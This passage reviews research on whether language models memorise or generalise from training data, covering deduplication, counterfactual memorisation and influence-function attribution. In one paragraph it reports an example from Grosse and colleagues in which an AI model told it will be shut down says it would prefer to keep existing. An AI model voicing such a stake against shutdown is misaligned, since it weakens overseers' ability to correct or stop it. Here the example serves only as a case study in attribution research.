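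*How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) earlier found the opposite pattern, according to Merrill and colleagues. In text from smaller models, only 2% to 3% of two-token sequences were new, compared with 6% in human text, while long sequences were new more often than in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier models were smaller and had only 40 gigabytes of training data. The choice of human text may also matter, since the earlier experiment used validation text. Pythia's output also appears more novel than human writing when compared with the Pile's validation set, because that set contains so much duplicated text.

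Novelty also depends on how tokens are selected. With ordinary random sampling, 93% of Pythia's ten-token sequences were new, compared with only 69% when the most probable token was always selected. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so novelty can change without any change in what the model has learned.

Pythia predicted the last token of a sequence better when the whole sequence occurred in the training data, and better still when it occurred often. Merrill and colleagues point out that this could distort tests that compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers. In the Pile, "a)" is more than twice as common as "d)", and "is" is about five times as common as "are". A model could prefer the right multiple-choice option partly because its label is common, or the right verb partly because its form is common.

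### New wording and new inferences

A model can express a stored answer in new words. If it has memorised that 24 × 18 = 432 and writes "Janet's 24 boxes of 18 muffins give her 432 muffins", most of the long sequences in that sentence are probably new, even though the model recalled the product. A high n-novelty score therefore does not show that the model worked anything out. Nonsense is also highly novel, as in Merrill and colleagues' example of a model that writes "n-gram" four times in a row, a sequence that does not occur in the Dolma corpus.

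Familiar wording can also express a new inference. Asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may combine the two facts and answer "United States". That phrase is very common in English corpora, so its n-novelty is zero, even though the inference may not appear in any training document. Merrill and colleagues suggest that n-novelty sets an upper limit on how much of a text is new in meaning, because repeated wording usually repeats the meaning too. That is reasonable for long passages but not for short answers, whose meaning depends on the question.

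### Distributional memorisation

In *Generalization V.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) count n-grams from the question and the answer together to estimate how closely a model's probabilities follow its training data. They developed this method from a workshop paper (Antoniades, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

One of their TriviaQA questions asks which singer had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". The method works as follows:

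1. Pair each n-gram in the question with the answer, as in "first time ever" and "Roberta Flack". For longer answers, pair it with each n-gram in the answer.
2. Turn both halves of each pair into embeddings, and keep the pair only if they are similar enough to suggest a related meaning.
3. Use WIMBD to count how often the two halves occur together in the pretraining corpus, and discard pairs that never do.
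4. Calculate the probability of the answer part given the question part.
5. Combine the pairs into one corpus probability for each answer, and compare it with the language model's own probability.

The probability in step 4 is

*P*(*a* | *q*) = count(*q* and *a* together) / count(*q*)

where *q* is the n-gram from the question and *a* is the n-gram from the answer. If "first time ever" occurred 1,000 times in the corpus, 20 of them with "Roberta Flack", the probability would be 0.02. Unlike the unbounded n-gram model, this method can connect words that are far apart.

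Distributional memorisation is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities. To calculate it, one ranks the *m* answers by each probability and takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each answer. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the results for Pythia models of different sizes.

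| Test | Correlation | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 for n = 3 | Rises |
| MMLU, subjects classed as knowledge | Above 0.25 for n = 3 | Falls |
| MMLU, subjects classed as reasoning | Highest for n = 5 | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | No reliable trend |
| GSM8K | Not significant | No reliable trend |

The paper gives two conflicting correlations for TriviaQA at n = 5, first one below 0.25 and shortly afterwards one above 0.35. The second figure probably belongs to n = 3, because the paper describes n = 3 as clearly stronger and later refers back to that result.

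Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for translation and reasoning. The TriviaQA result is what one would expect if the models recall facts. The division of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, into knowledge and reasoning is more doubtful. For example, they class logical fallacies as knowledge, and professional law and college biology as reasoning. A different division might change the contrast between the two groups.

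### Low correlation in models that fail

The conclusion about reasoning depends on treating a low correlation as evidence of generalisation. But a model that guesses also has a low correlation, because its probabilities are unrelated to the corpus. A high correlation is ambiguous too. The lookup table and the noisy rule from the earlier hypothetical example could both produce one if each model's confidence in an answer matched its chance of being right and common numbers had higher corpus probabilities.

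| Hypothetical model | Accuracy | Correlation with corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Higher on common numbers | High |
| Multiplication rule that misreads rare numbers | Higher on common numbers | High |
| Perfect multiplication rule | 100% on all numbers | None |
| Random guessing | Near zero on all numbers | None |

The correlation is informative only together with accuracy, which distinguishes the perfect rule from guessing. Even together, the two measures cannot distinguish the lookup table from the noisy rule. Testing products that never occur in the corpus could distinguish them, but the method discards pairs with a count of zero.

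The models were close to guessing on GSM8K, so there is little point in using their results to ask whether they solve problems by recall or by generalisation. The Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters answered fewer than 3% of the problems correctly. An OLMo model also scored below 3% with one of two prompts, and 3.1% with the other. Versions trained to follow instructions reached at most 7.9%.

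Because the GSM8K correlations were not significant, the researchers used the normalised Kendall distance instead, which is the share of answer pairs that the model and the corpus rank in opposite order. This distance increased with model size, which they interpret as growing generalisation. But a model with random probabilities would disagree with the corpus on about half the pairs. A large distance therefore shows only that a model does not follow these counts, which could be because it reasons or because its probabilities are close to random.

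Translation is a better case for Wang and colleagues' view, because larger models do translate better. Accuracy also rose with the number of related phrase pairs in the corpus, which they attribute to better generalisation from more relevant data rather than to memorisation. They therefore accept that a rise in accuracy with frequency does not in itself indicate recall.

As further evidence, Wang and colleagues report that larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in the corpus. This appears to contradict Merrill and colleagues, who found less novelty in larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Merrill and colleagues prompted the models with text similar to the Pile. But Merrill and colleagues used no prompt when they compared model sizes, so this explanation cannot be right.

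A more likely explanation is that Merrill and colleagues report the share of sequences that are new, while Wang and colleagues report the number of new pairs whose meanings match. A better translation contains more matching pairs of every kind. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the 12-billion-parameter model's Spanish translation has eight matching pairs and the 410-million-parameter model's has five. The increase in new pairs may therefore reflect better translation without showing how the model achieved it.

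The trend for factual questions depends on the formula used to measure memorisation. In the workshop version, Antoniades and colleagues estimated the corpus probability differently and used a linear regression to measure how well it predicted the model's probabilities. For TriviaQA, the fit worsened as models grew, then improved slightly. They concluded that small models memorise and large ones generalise. In the later version, which also used Pythia models and the Pile, they found that memorisation in TriviaQA increased with model size. Both measures are reasonable, so neither trend is reliable without independent evidence of recall.

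### The gradient check and the rewritten prompts

Because correlations cannot show that particular documents affected an answer, Wang and colleagues also estimated the influence of training documents. They checked whether adjusting the model to predict a document better would also make it predict the test answer better. For each question, they compared 50 random documents containing both halves of a pair with documents containing only the answer half. Documents with both halves had more influence in TriviaQA, MMLU and, by the smallest margin, translation. They did not run this check on GSM8K.

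As models grew, the estimated influence increased slightly for TriviaQA and decreased for MMLU and translation, in line with the correlations. This supports using pairs rather than single phrases to find relevant text. It is weaker evidence about recall, because a document can influence an answer by teaching a general pattern as well as by supplying the answer. For example, a French and an English phrase in the same document might help a model learn to translate the words in those phrases when they appear in other sentences.

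Finally, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for TriviaQA and GSM8K in more common or less common wording. On TriviaQA, all five models were more accurate with the more common wording, by 0.3 to 19 percentage points. On GSM8K, the less common wording did better, but by no more than 1.6 points. For Pythia-12B the difference was 0.1 points, or about one problem. They tested only one instruction of each kind per corpus, and rewriting an instruction can change how clear it is as well as how common its wording is.

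A stronger version of the experiment would use tasks that the models can do and compare their correlations only at similar levels of accuracy. It would also keep the question-answer pairs that never occur together in the corpus.

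## Deduplication and the recall of repeated text

Unlike n-gram controls, which leave the training data unchanged, deduplication removes repeated passages before the model trains. If recall depends on repetition, a model trained on deduplicated text should recall less, and more of its correct answers should come from something other than stored text.

Web text is full of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, even though its creators had already tried to remove duplicates from the corpus.

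### How programs find duplicates

Lee and colleagues found exact repeats with a suffix array, which lists the positions in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each one, and also allows fast phrase counts. For the word "banana", the endings in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Two neighbouring entries begin with "ana", so a program can find repeats by comparing each entry with the next one instead of comparing every passage with every other. When two documents shared at least 50 consecutive tokens, the researchers deleted the shared passage from one document.

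This method misses near-duplicates, such as flight advertisements that are identical except for the cities and dates. For these the researchers used MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard index of two documents:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*A* and *B* are the sets of n-grams in the two documents, so *J* is the number of n-grams in both divided by the number in either. Lee and colleagues used 5-grams. The invented sentence "The shop sold 24 boxes of 18 muffins on Monday" has ten words and therefore six 5-grams. The table compares it with three other sentences.

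| Second sentence | 5-grams in both | 5-grams in either | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sold 24 boxes of 18 muffins on Friday | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| The shop sold 24 crates of 18 muffins on Monday | 1 | 11 | 0.09 |
| Monday's sales came to 24 boxes, each holding 18 muffins | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A single changed word lowers the index this much only in short texts. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word document would leave an index of about 0.98.

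C4 has 360 million documents, far too many to compare every pair directly. MinHash uses a hash function, which gives each n-gram a number that is effectively random, and keeps the smallest number for each document. Every n-gram in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents match if that n-gram is in both. The chance of a match is therefore *J*. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 numbers per document in 450 groups of 20, and treated two documents as possible duplicates if all 20 numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

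*P* = 1 − (1 − *J*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which is about 0.04% when *J* is 0.5, 30% when it is 0.7 and 99.5% when it is 0.8.

The program then checks whether the edit similarity of each candidate pair exceeds 0.8. To compute edit similarity, it divides the number of token changes needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. The sentence about crates would pass, with a similarity of 0.9 if each word is one token, but its Jaccard index is so low that the program would almost certainly never check it.

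Later corpora use variations on these methods. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes MinHash, suffix arrays and Bloom filters (compact structures for checking whether a passage has already appeared). It notes that MinHash and the paper's own Bloom-filter tool define duplicates differently, so two "deduplicated" corpora may have had quite different text removed.

### Repetition and word-for-word output

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data.

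| Training data | After one pass (%) | After two passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926 | 1.571 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138 | 0.168 |

Copying fell to roughly a tenth of its earlier rate, and the models predicted new text about as well as before or better. When given the opening of a training document that had duplicates, the original model continued it almost word for word over 40% of the time. The other two models did this less often, but still more often than for documents without duplicates, which suggests that some repetition remained in their training data.

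In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how often models regenerate a passage depending on how many times it occurs in the training data. Passages that occurred ten times appeared in the models' output about 1,000 times as often as passages that occurred once. If models copied in proportion to frequency, the ratio would be ten. The researchers also generated a million texts from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character training passages, and the one trained without exact repeats reproduced 68,090.

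People often repeat text that is easy to predict, so comparing passages repeated different numbers of times does not fully separate repetition from predictability. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a control for this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave GPT-Neo models and GPT-J the start of passages from the Pile and checked whether each model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They repeated the test with GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the GPT-Neo model's completions therefore depended on training on the Pile.

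The share of passages a model completed rose roughly in line with the logarithm of three quantities:

- **Repetition.** Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, and completed highly repeated ones much more often.
- **Model size.** A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Prompt length.** GPT-J completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

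These percentages are high because the sample deliberately over-represents repeated text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, GPT-J completed 7%. Models also recall more when the prompt is longer, so failure with a short prompt, as most test questions are, is weak evidence that a model has not stored a text.

Predictability can still distort the results. For T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, passages repeated 138 to 158 times, which were mainly blank space, were easier to complete than those repeated 159 to 196 times.

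Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, removing exact repeats lowered the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. But deduplication did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, probably because it missed some of the copies. No similar comparison seems to exist for a large model released in 2025 or 2026.

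### Counterfactual memorisation

A better way to separate recall from predictability is to find out how well models predict a text they have not trained on. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text *x* as

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* in *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*′), *x*) | *x* not in *S*′]

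where *S* and *S*′ are random parts of the corpus, *A*(*S*) is the model that results from training on *S*, and *M* is its score on *x*, here the share of tokens it predicts correctly. E means the average over many such models.

Suppose models predict 80% of the tokens in a report on a village fire if they have trained on it and 30% if they haven't. The difference, 0.5, is the report's counterfactual memorisation, so much of the models' accuracy on the report comes from training on that one document. For a standard notice about share prices, the scores might be 80% and 78%. Its counterfactual memorisation is 0.02, because models can learn the same wording from similar notices. In the researchers' data, notices about stock options scored about 0.04, while an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65.

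Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three corpora, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the team could use the same models to score every document. The models were small, with 112 million parameters, and were trained for 60 passes over their data, which encourages memorisation.

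A low score is ambiguous, however, because removing one document leaves its copies in place. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). If a document has ten other copies, a random quarter of the corpus that omits it has about a 6% chance of omitting all ten. Nearly all the models meant to be trained without the text were therefore trained on a copy of it. The equation 24 × 18 = 432 could appear in hundreds of documents, each with a score near zero, even if the model answers purely from memory. To detect that kind of recall, researchers have to remove all the relevant documents together, as in the retraining experiments on facts.

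### A measure that needs no retraining

Training hundreds of models is too expensive at commercial scale. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, therefore propose a test that uses only the finished model and samples of its training text. They divide a training passage into an opening *p* and a continuation *s*, and count it as memorised if

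*P*(*s* | *p*) > *m* and *P*(*s* | *p*) / *P*(*s*) > *n*

where *m* and *n* are thresholds. *P*(*s*) is the probability of the continuation in general, which they estimate by averaging its probability after 5,000 random openings from the training data. After "The murder was committed by", a model might continue with "John Doe" because that name is common everywhere. The ratio would then be low, and the passage would not count as memorised.

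By this test, 55% to 90% of the passages that would otherwise count as memorised by the largest OPT and Llama models were common continuations. The share depends heavily on *n*, which the researchers set using the average ratio for passages they considered easy to predict. To validate the measure, they compared it with counterfactual memorisation on 50 passages, retraining a small GPT-2 model without each one. The correlation of 0.71 is encouraging, but the sample was very small. They also warn that the estimate of *P*(*s*) may be biased for post-trained models, which include most commercial ones.

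A model can recall a continuation even if it is common. One of the low-scoring examples is "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", a name that a model can hardly work out from a general rule. In arithmetic, the opposite can happen, and a continuation can score high even if the model didn't recall it. "432" is unlikely after a random opening but likely after "24 × 18 =", whether the model recalls the product or calculates it. The table shows the expected result of each measure in some hypothetical cases.

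| How the model continues the text | Counterfactual memorisation | Prior-aware ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a product from one document | High | High |
| Recalls a product from hundreds of documents | Low | High |
| Multiplies | Low | High |
| Uses a phrase that is likely almost anywhere | Low | Low |

Neither measure distinguishes a frequently stated product from one the model calculates, which is the distinction that matters most for the performance gap.

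### What deduplication leaves behind

Deduplication removes repeated passages, but a term can be frequent even if no passage is repeated. The number 24 occurs in recipes, timetables and football results that have nothing else in common. Even "24 × 18 = 432" is far shorter than 50 tokens, so it could appear on a thousand different web pages and survive deduplication. The Pythia models in the arithmetic experiment were trained on a deduplicated Pile, and the largest still had a wide multiplication gap.

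Deduplication keeps one copy of each repeated passage, so even perfect deduplication would not remove a test question from the corpus. Removing test questions requires a separate check, such as the search for 13-gram overlaps used for GPT-3.

Paraphrases also survive deduplication. The reworded muffin sentence has the same numbers as the original but shares no 5-gram with it. Kandpal and colleagues called detecting text with the same meaning in different words a challenging open problem. The problem remains in recent corpora. Olmo 3's training data, for example, contains reworded test problems.

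Models might also learn a passage from much looser copies. Tiwari and colleagues trained small models on mixtures of exact copies and garbled versions that kept only 20% of a passage's tokens. Counterfactual memorisation was higher when the mixture had more exact copies and fewer garbled ones. The researchers take this as evidence that models can generalise from the garbled versions. But they changed the number of exact and garbled copies at the same time, and more exact copies would raise the score even if the model had learned nothing from the garbled ones.

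### Completing text after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested directly whether removing a passage prevents a model from completing it. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and proceeded as follows:

1. Give the model the first 25 tokens of each training document and record the cases where it produces the next 25 exactly.
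2. Delete every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains, and repeat the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When the researchers also deleted text that shared only shorter n-grams with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining completions therefore depended on text that overlapped the passage, including near-duplicates and short fragments. The model could complete other passages without a copy because they followed a pattern such as counting.

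Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-deletion experiment in their combined training run, removing every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages. Many of the passages they found were software licences and other standard wording, which exist in many slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could exploit this weakness to pass an n-gram check while teaching a model the text that the check is meant to exclude. They built fine-tuning data that contained no n-gram of a chosen length from a target text, and the model still learned to complete the text. One method was to train it on many overlapping fragments, each just too short to count as a match. They tested only six texts, so the results don't show how often this would work.

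### Reciting frequent text and recollecting rare text

Low frequency does not rule out memorisation either. Prashanth and colleagues divide memorised passages that do not follow a simple pattern into recitation, where the corpus contains at least six duplicates of the passage, and recollection, where it contains fewer. Recitation accounts for most memorised text in Pythia models of every size, but recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of memorised passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. If this trend continues, larger models will store more rare text, and a correct answer to a rare question will be weaker evidence that the model has learned a general rule.

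Some of this text may look rare only because counts of exact duplicates exclude near copies. Many of the recollected passages are legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model has memorised small differences between versions of a familiar text. However, among passages with few exact duplicates, those with more near matches were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less likely, so near copies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

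Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, investigated why some passages need repetition and others don't. At different stages of Pythia's training, they simulated an update on a batch of text and calculated how each part of it would change the model's loss on a passage, meaning its average −log *p* per token. The effect of one part is

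effect = −(sensitivity × size of update × cos θ)

where sensitivity is how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the parameters, and θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would increase the loss if subtracted in reverse.

The value of cos θ is 1 when the update moves the parameters in exactly the direction that lowers the loss fastest, 0 when the update doesn't affect the passage, and negative when it makes the passage harder to predict.

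In the one-billion-parameter model, training on a passage moved the parameters more directly towards predicting it if the passage was one the model memorised. The average cos θ, which measures this directness, was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the rest. Updates from other training text worked against the recited passages but had almost no average effect on the recollected ones. This suggests that a model needs repetition to recite a passage because other training keeps overwriting what it has learned, whereas it can retain a recollected passage after a few occurrences.

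This evidence comes from only 32 passages of each kind. The updates were also simulated, because the public Pythia checkpoints do not include everything needed to reconstruct the real ones. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the completions on the public list of memorised passages, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. The same passage can therefore count as memorised on one machine but not on another if the criterion is a strict word-for-word match.

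*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) reports that changing the training objective to favour confident predictions made even passages that occurred once easier to recall, although frequent passages remained easier still. The paper lists OPT models with 250 million and 27 billion parameters, but no released OPT models have those sizes, so its numbers need checking.

Term frequency may matter even for text that a model has seen only once. Prashanth and colleagues found that passages containing rare tokens were less likely to be recollected. If two worked multiplications each occurred in a single document, the model might still memorize the one with more common numbers more easily. An evaluator who matched the two problems on the number of documents that state the answer would then find a gap in accuracy, even though the model used a rule for neither.

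## Tracing answers to training documents

Corpus counts can show that 24 and 432 often occur together, but not whether a model answers 432 because of the passages that contain both. Researchers use training data attribution to try to determine this for individual answers. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a developer removed a training example or changed its weight.

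Retraining the model without each document in turn would measure that document's effect exactly but take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect from a model that is already trained.

### Matching the wording of an answer

Text matching solves the easier problem of finding training documents that resemble the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), the best-known tool, comes from the Allen Institute for AI and traces a model's outputs through trillions of training tokens. Like infini-gram, it uses a suffix array to find the longest passages of an output that occur word for word in the training data. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain these passages. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

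A match depends on exact wording. In tests on computer code with renamed variables, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many unrelated documents share.

A match also doesn't show that the document had any effect on the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. But short answers are hard to trace by text matching, because an answer such as "432" occurs in a vast number of documents and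 the matches don't show which ones affected the model's answer.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, *J*(θ) for its average loss over the corpus, *L*(*x*, θ) for its loss on document *x*, and *f*(θ) for the answer's score, here its log probability. The derivation has four steps:

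1. Training is supposed to find the parameters θ* where *J* is lowest. The gradient of *J*, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero there.
2. Give document *x* a small extra weight ε. At the new best parameters, ∇*J*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*x*, θ) = 0.
3. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is *H* · dθ*/dε + ∇*L*(*x*, θ*) = 0, so the parameters shift at the rate dθ*/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*, θ*). Here *H* is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how each slope of *J* changes as each parameter changes.
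4. Multiply this shift by the gradient of the answer's score to find the effect on the answer:

influence of *x* = −∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ*)

If the influence is positive, giving the document more weight makes the answer more probable. Setting ε to −1/*N* estimates the effect of removing one of *N* documents.

To see what the curvature matrix does, suppose a model has two parameters and the answer's score rises equally with both, so its gradient is (1, 1). Document A affects only the first parameter, with a loss gradient of (−2, 0), and document B only the second, with (0, −1). The rest of the corpus holds the first parameter tightly in place (a curvature of 4) and the second loosely (0.5). A's influence is 2/4 = 0.5 and B's is 1/0.5 = 2. A therefore has a quarter of B's influence, though without the curvature matrix it would seem twice as influential.

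For a model with seven billion parameters, *H* has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the network's layers as independent and replaces each layer's curvature matrix with a combination of two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from 256 trillion to about 32 million.

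The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop before that. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downward, so *H* may have no usable inverse. The usual fixes make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. They interpret the result as an estimate of how the model would change if it stayed close to its current parameters, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations of the network during training. This limitation is serious here because learning an abstract rule may involve such a reorganisation, as grokking suggests.

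### Adding up gradient products over checkpoints

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a simpler method, TracIn, that needs no curvature matrix. When a model trains on document *z* at step *t*, with a learning rate η, its parameters change by −η∇*L*(*z*, θₜ). The loss on a test answer *q* therefore changes by approximately

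−η ∇*L*(*q*, θₜ) · ∇*L*(*z*, θₜ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on *z* makes the answer more likely. In practice, researchers compute this product at several checkpoints and add the results.

TracIn does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it accounts for how the model responded to a document at different stages of training. But it counts only the immediate effect of each update, not how later training preserves or overwrites that effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using only some checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. With a single checkpoint, the method just measures how similar two gradients are, much like the gradient check that Wang and colleagues used alongside distributional memorisation.

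### Abstraction and word order in larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had previously applied them to had 300 million. In one example, a person tells an AI assistant that it will soon be shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about whether a government had the right to continue. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the reply but had related themes. They included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

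The influence on a typical output was spread over many passages. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not usually produce text by memorising a handful of passages. That seems right for unusual passages, but when a fact or product appears in thousands of documents, the influence would be spread widely even if the model were only recalling it.

Surprisingly, they also found that this abstraction was limited, because a passage's influence fell to almost nothing when they reversed the order of its key phrases. This may help explain why OLMo 2 32B was inconsistent on symmetric relations, since a passage that names a married couple in one order may have little influence on a statement that names them in the other.

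### Factual and mathematical questions in Command R

The most direct use of attribution to distinguish recall from generalisation is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ranking every document in the corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled five million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens, from throughout training.

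Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The researchers chose facts so that each model got half of them right. The mathematics came from tasks that the model could do with at least 80% accuracy:

- The 7B model did 20 two-step calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7.
- Both models found the slope of a line through two points, for the same 20 pairs of points.
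- The 35B model solved 20 linear equations, such as 5*x* + 21 = 91.

The models wrote out their working, and the researchers calculated each document's influence on the whole response. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample, using keywords, a larger language model and manual checks. For mathematical questions they looked for every step, and counted the answer as found even if the steps were in separate documents.

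| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% | 2 questions |
| 35B | 30% | None |

(The paper also gives the 7B result for mathematics as 7.4%, but two out of 40 is 5%.)

Ruis and colleagues then tested whether the same documents mattered for different questions. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the influence scores of all five million documents. The scores should correlate little if a model stores each answer separately, but if it uses a shared method, documents that teach the method should matter for every question that needs it.

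The average correlation between factual questions was 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. Between slope questions, it was 0.32 for the 7B model. Shared wording could cause some correlation, so the researchers also used control questions that look mathematical but need no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For each task, they counted the pairs of questions that correlated more strongly with each other than any question in the task did with an unrelated question.

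| Task | Model | Pairs above this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |

The researchers concede that superficial similarities can mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. The result for slopes is much stronger.

Many of the influential documents showed a procedure. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model, and all 20 with the 35B model, the top 100 documents included one explaining how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁) for any two points. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were at least ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the corpus. Code was also over-represented among the documents that made the answers less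 likely and for the control questions, so its role in reasoning is less clear.

Relative to the information in the response, individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical responses than on factual ones, and their influence varied less between questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a broad set of documents that show how to solve a problem, and describe this strategy as "unlike retrieval".

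### Influential passages that do not state the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues avoid the problem of sampling by searching all 160 billion tokens of C4, on which they trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, which they can compute once and reuse for every question. It also scales the gradients to the same length so that a few documents with very large gradients don't dominate every ranking.

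Searching at this scale is much harder than earlier tests suggested. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a method for finding the training examples behind a fact, and Chang and colleagues repeated its test with 300 distractors per question. They measured the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the first passage that states the fact. The average was 0.401 on that test but 0.001 when the method searched 19.6 million sentences.

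For 5,415 facts, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the model. To measure the effect, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and checked whether the answer became more probable. This test favours gradient methods such as TrackStar, because they calculate roughly the effect of a single training step. It also doesn't measure how the model would have answered if it had never seen the passage.

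Many influential passages did not contain the fact. Some made a common name more likely, and others reinforced the kind of answer that a relation usually takes. A model might complete "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA" partly because of passages about other American colleges. In larger models and after more training, the influential passages were more often ones that contained the fact. Because a document can influence even a factual answer without containing it, the fact that influential documents for mathematics lack the answers is weaker evidence against recall than it first appears.

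### From influential documents to a general rule

A JavaScript function for computing slopes doesn't contain the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19). If the function helps the model answer a question about that slope, the model must be applying something it learned from the function to new numbers. But it may have learned only which numbers to subtract and which to divide. The model still has to work out that 19 − 62 is −43, which it could do by recall or with a collection of shortcuts.

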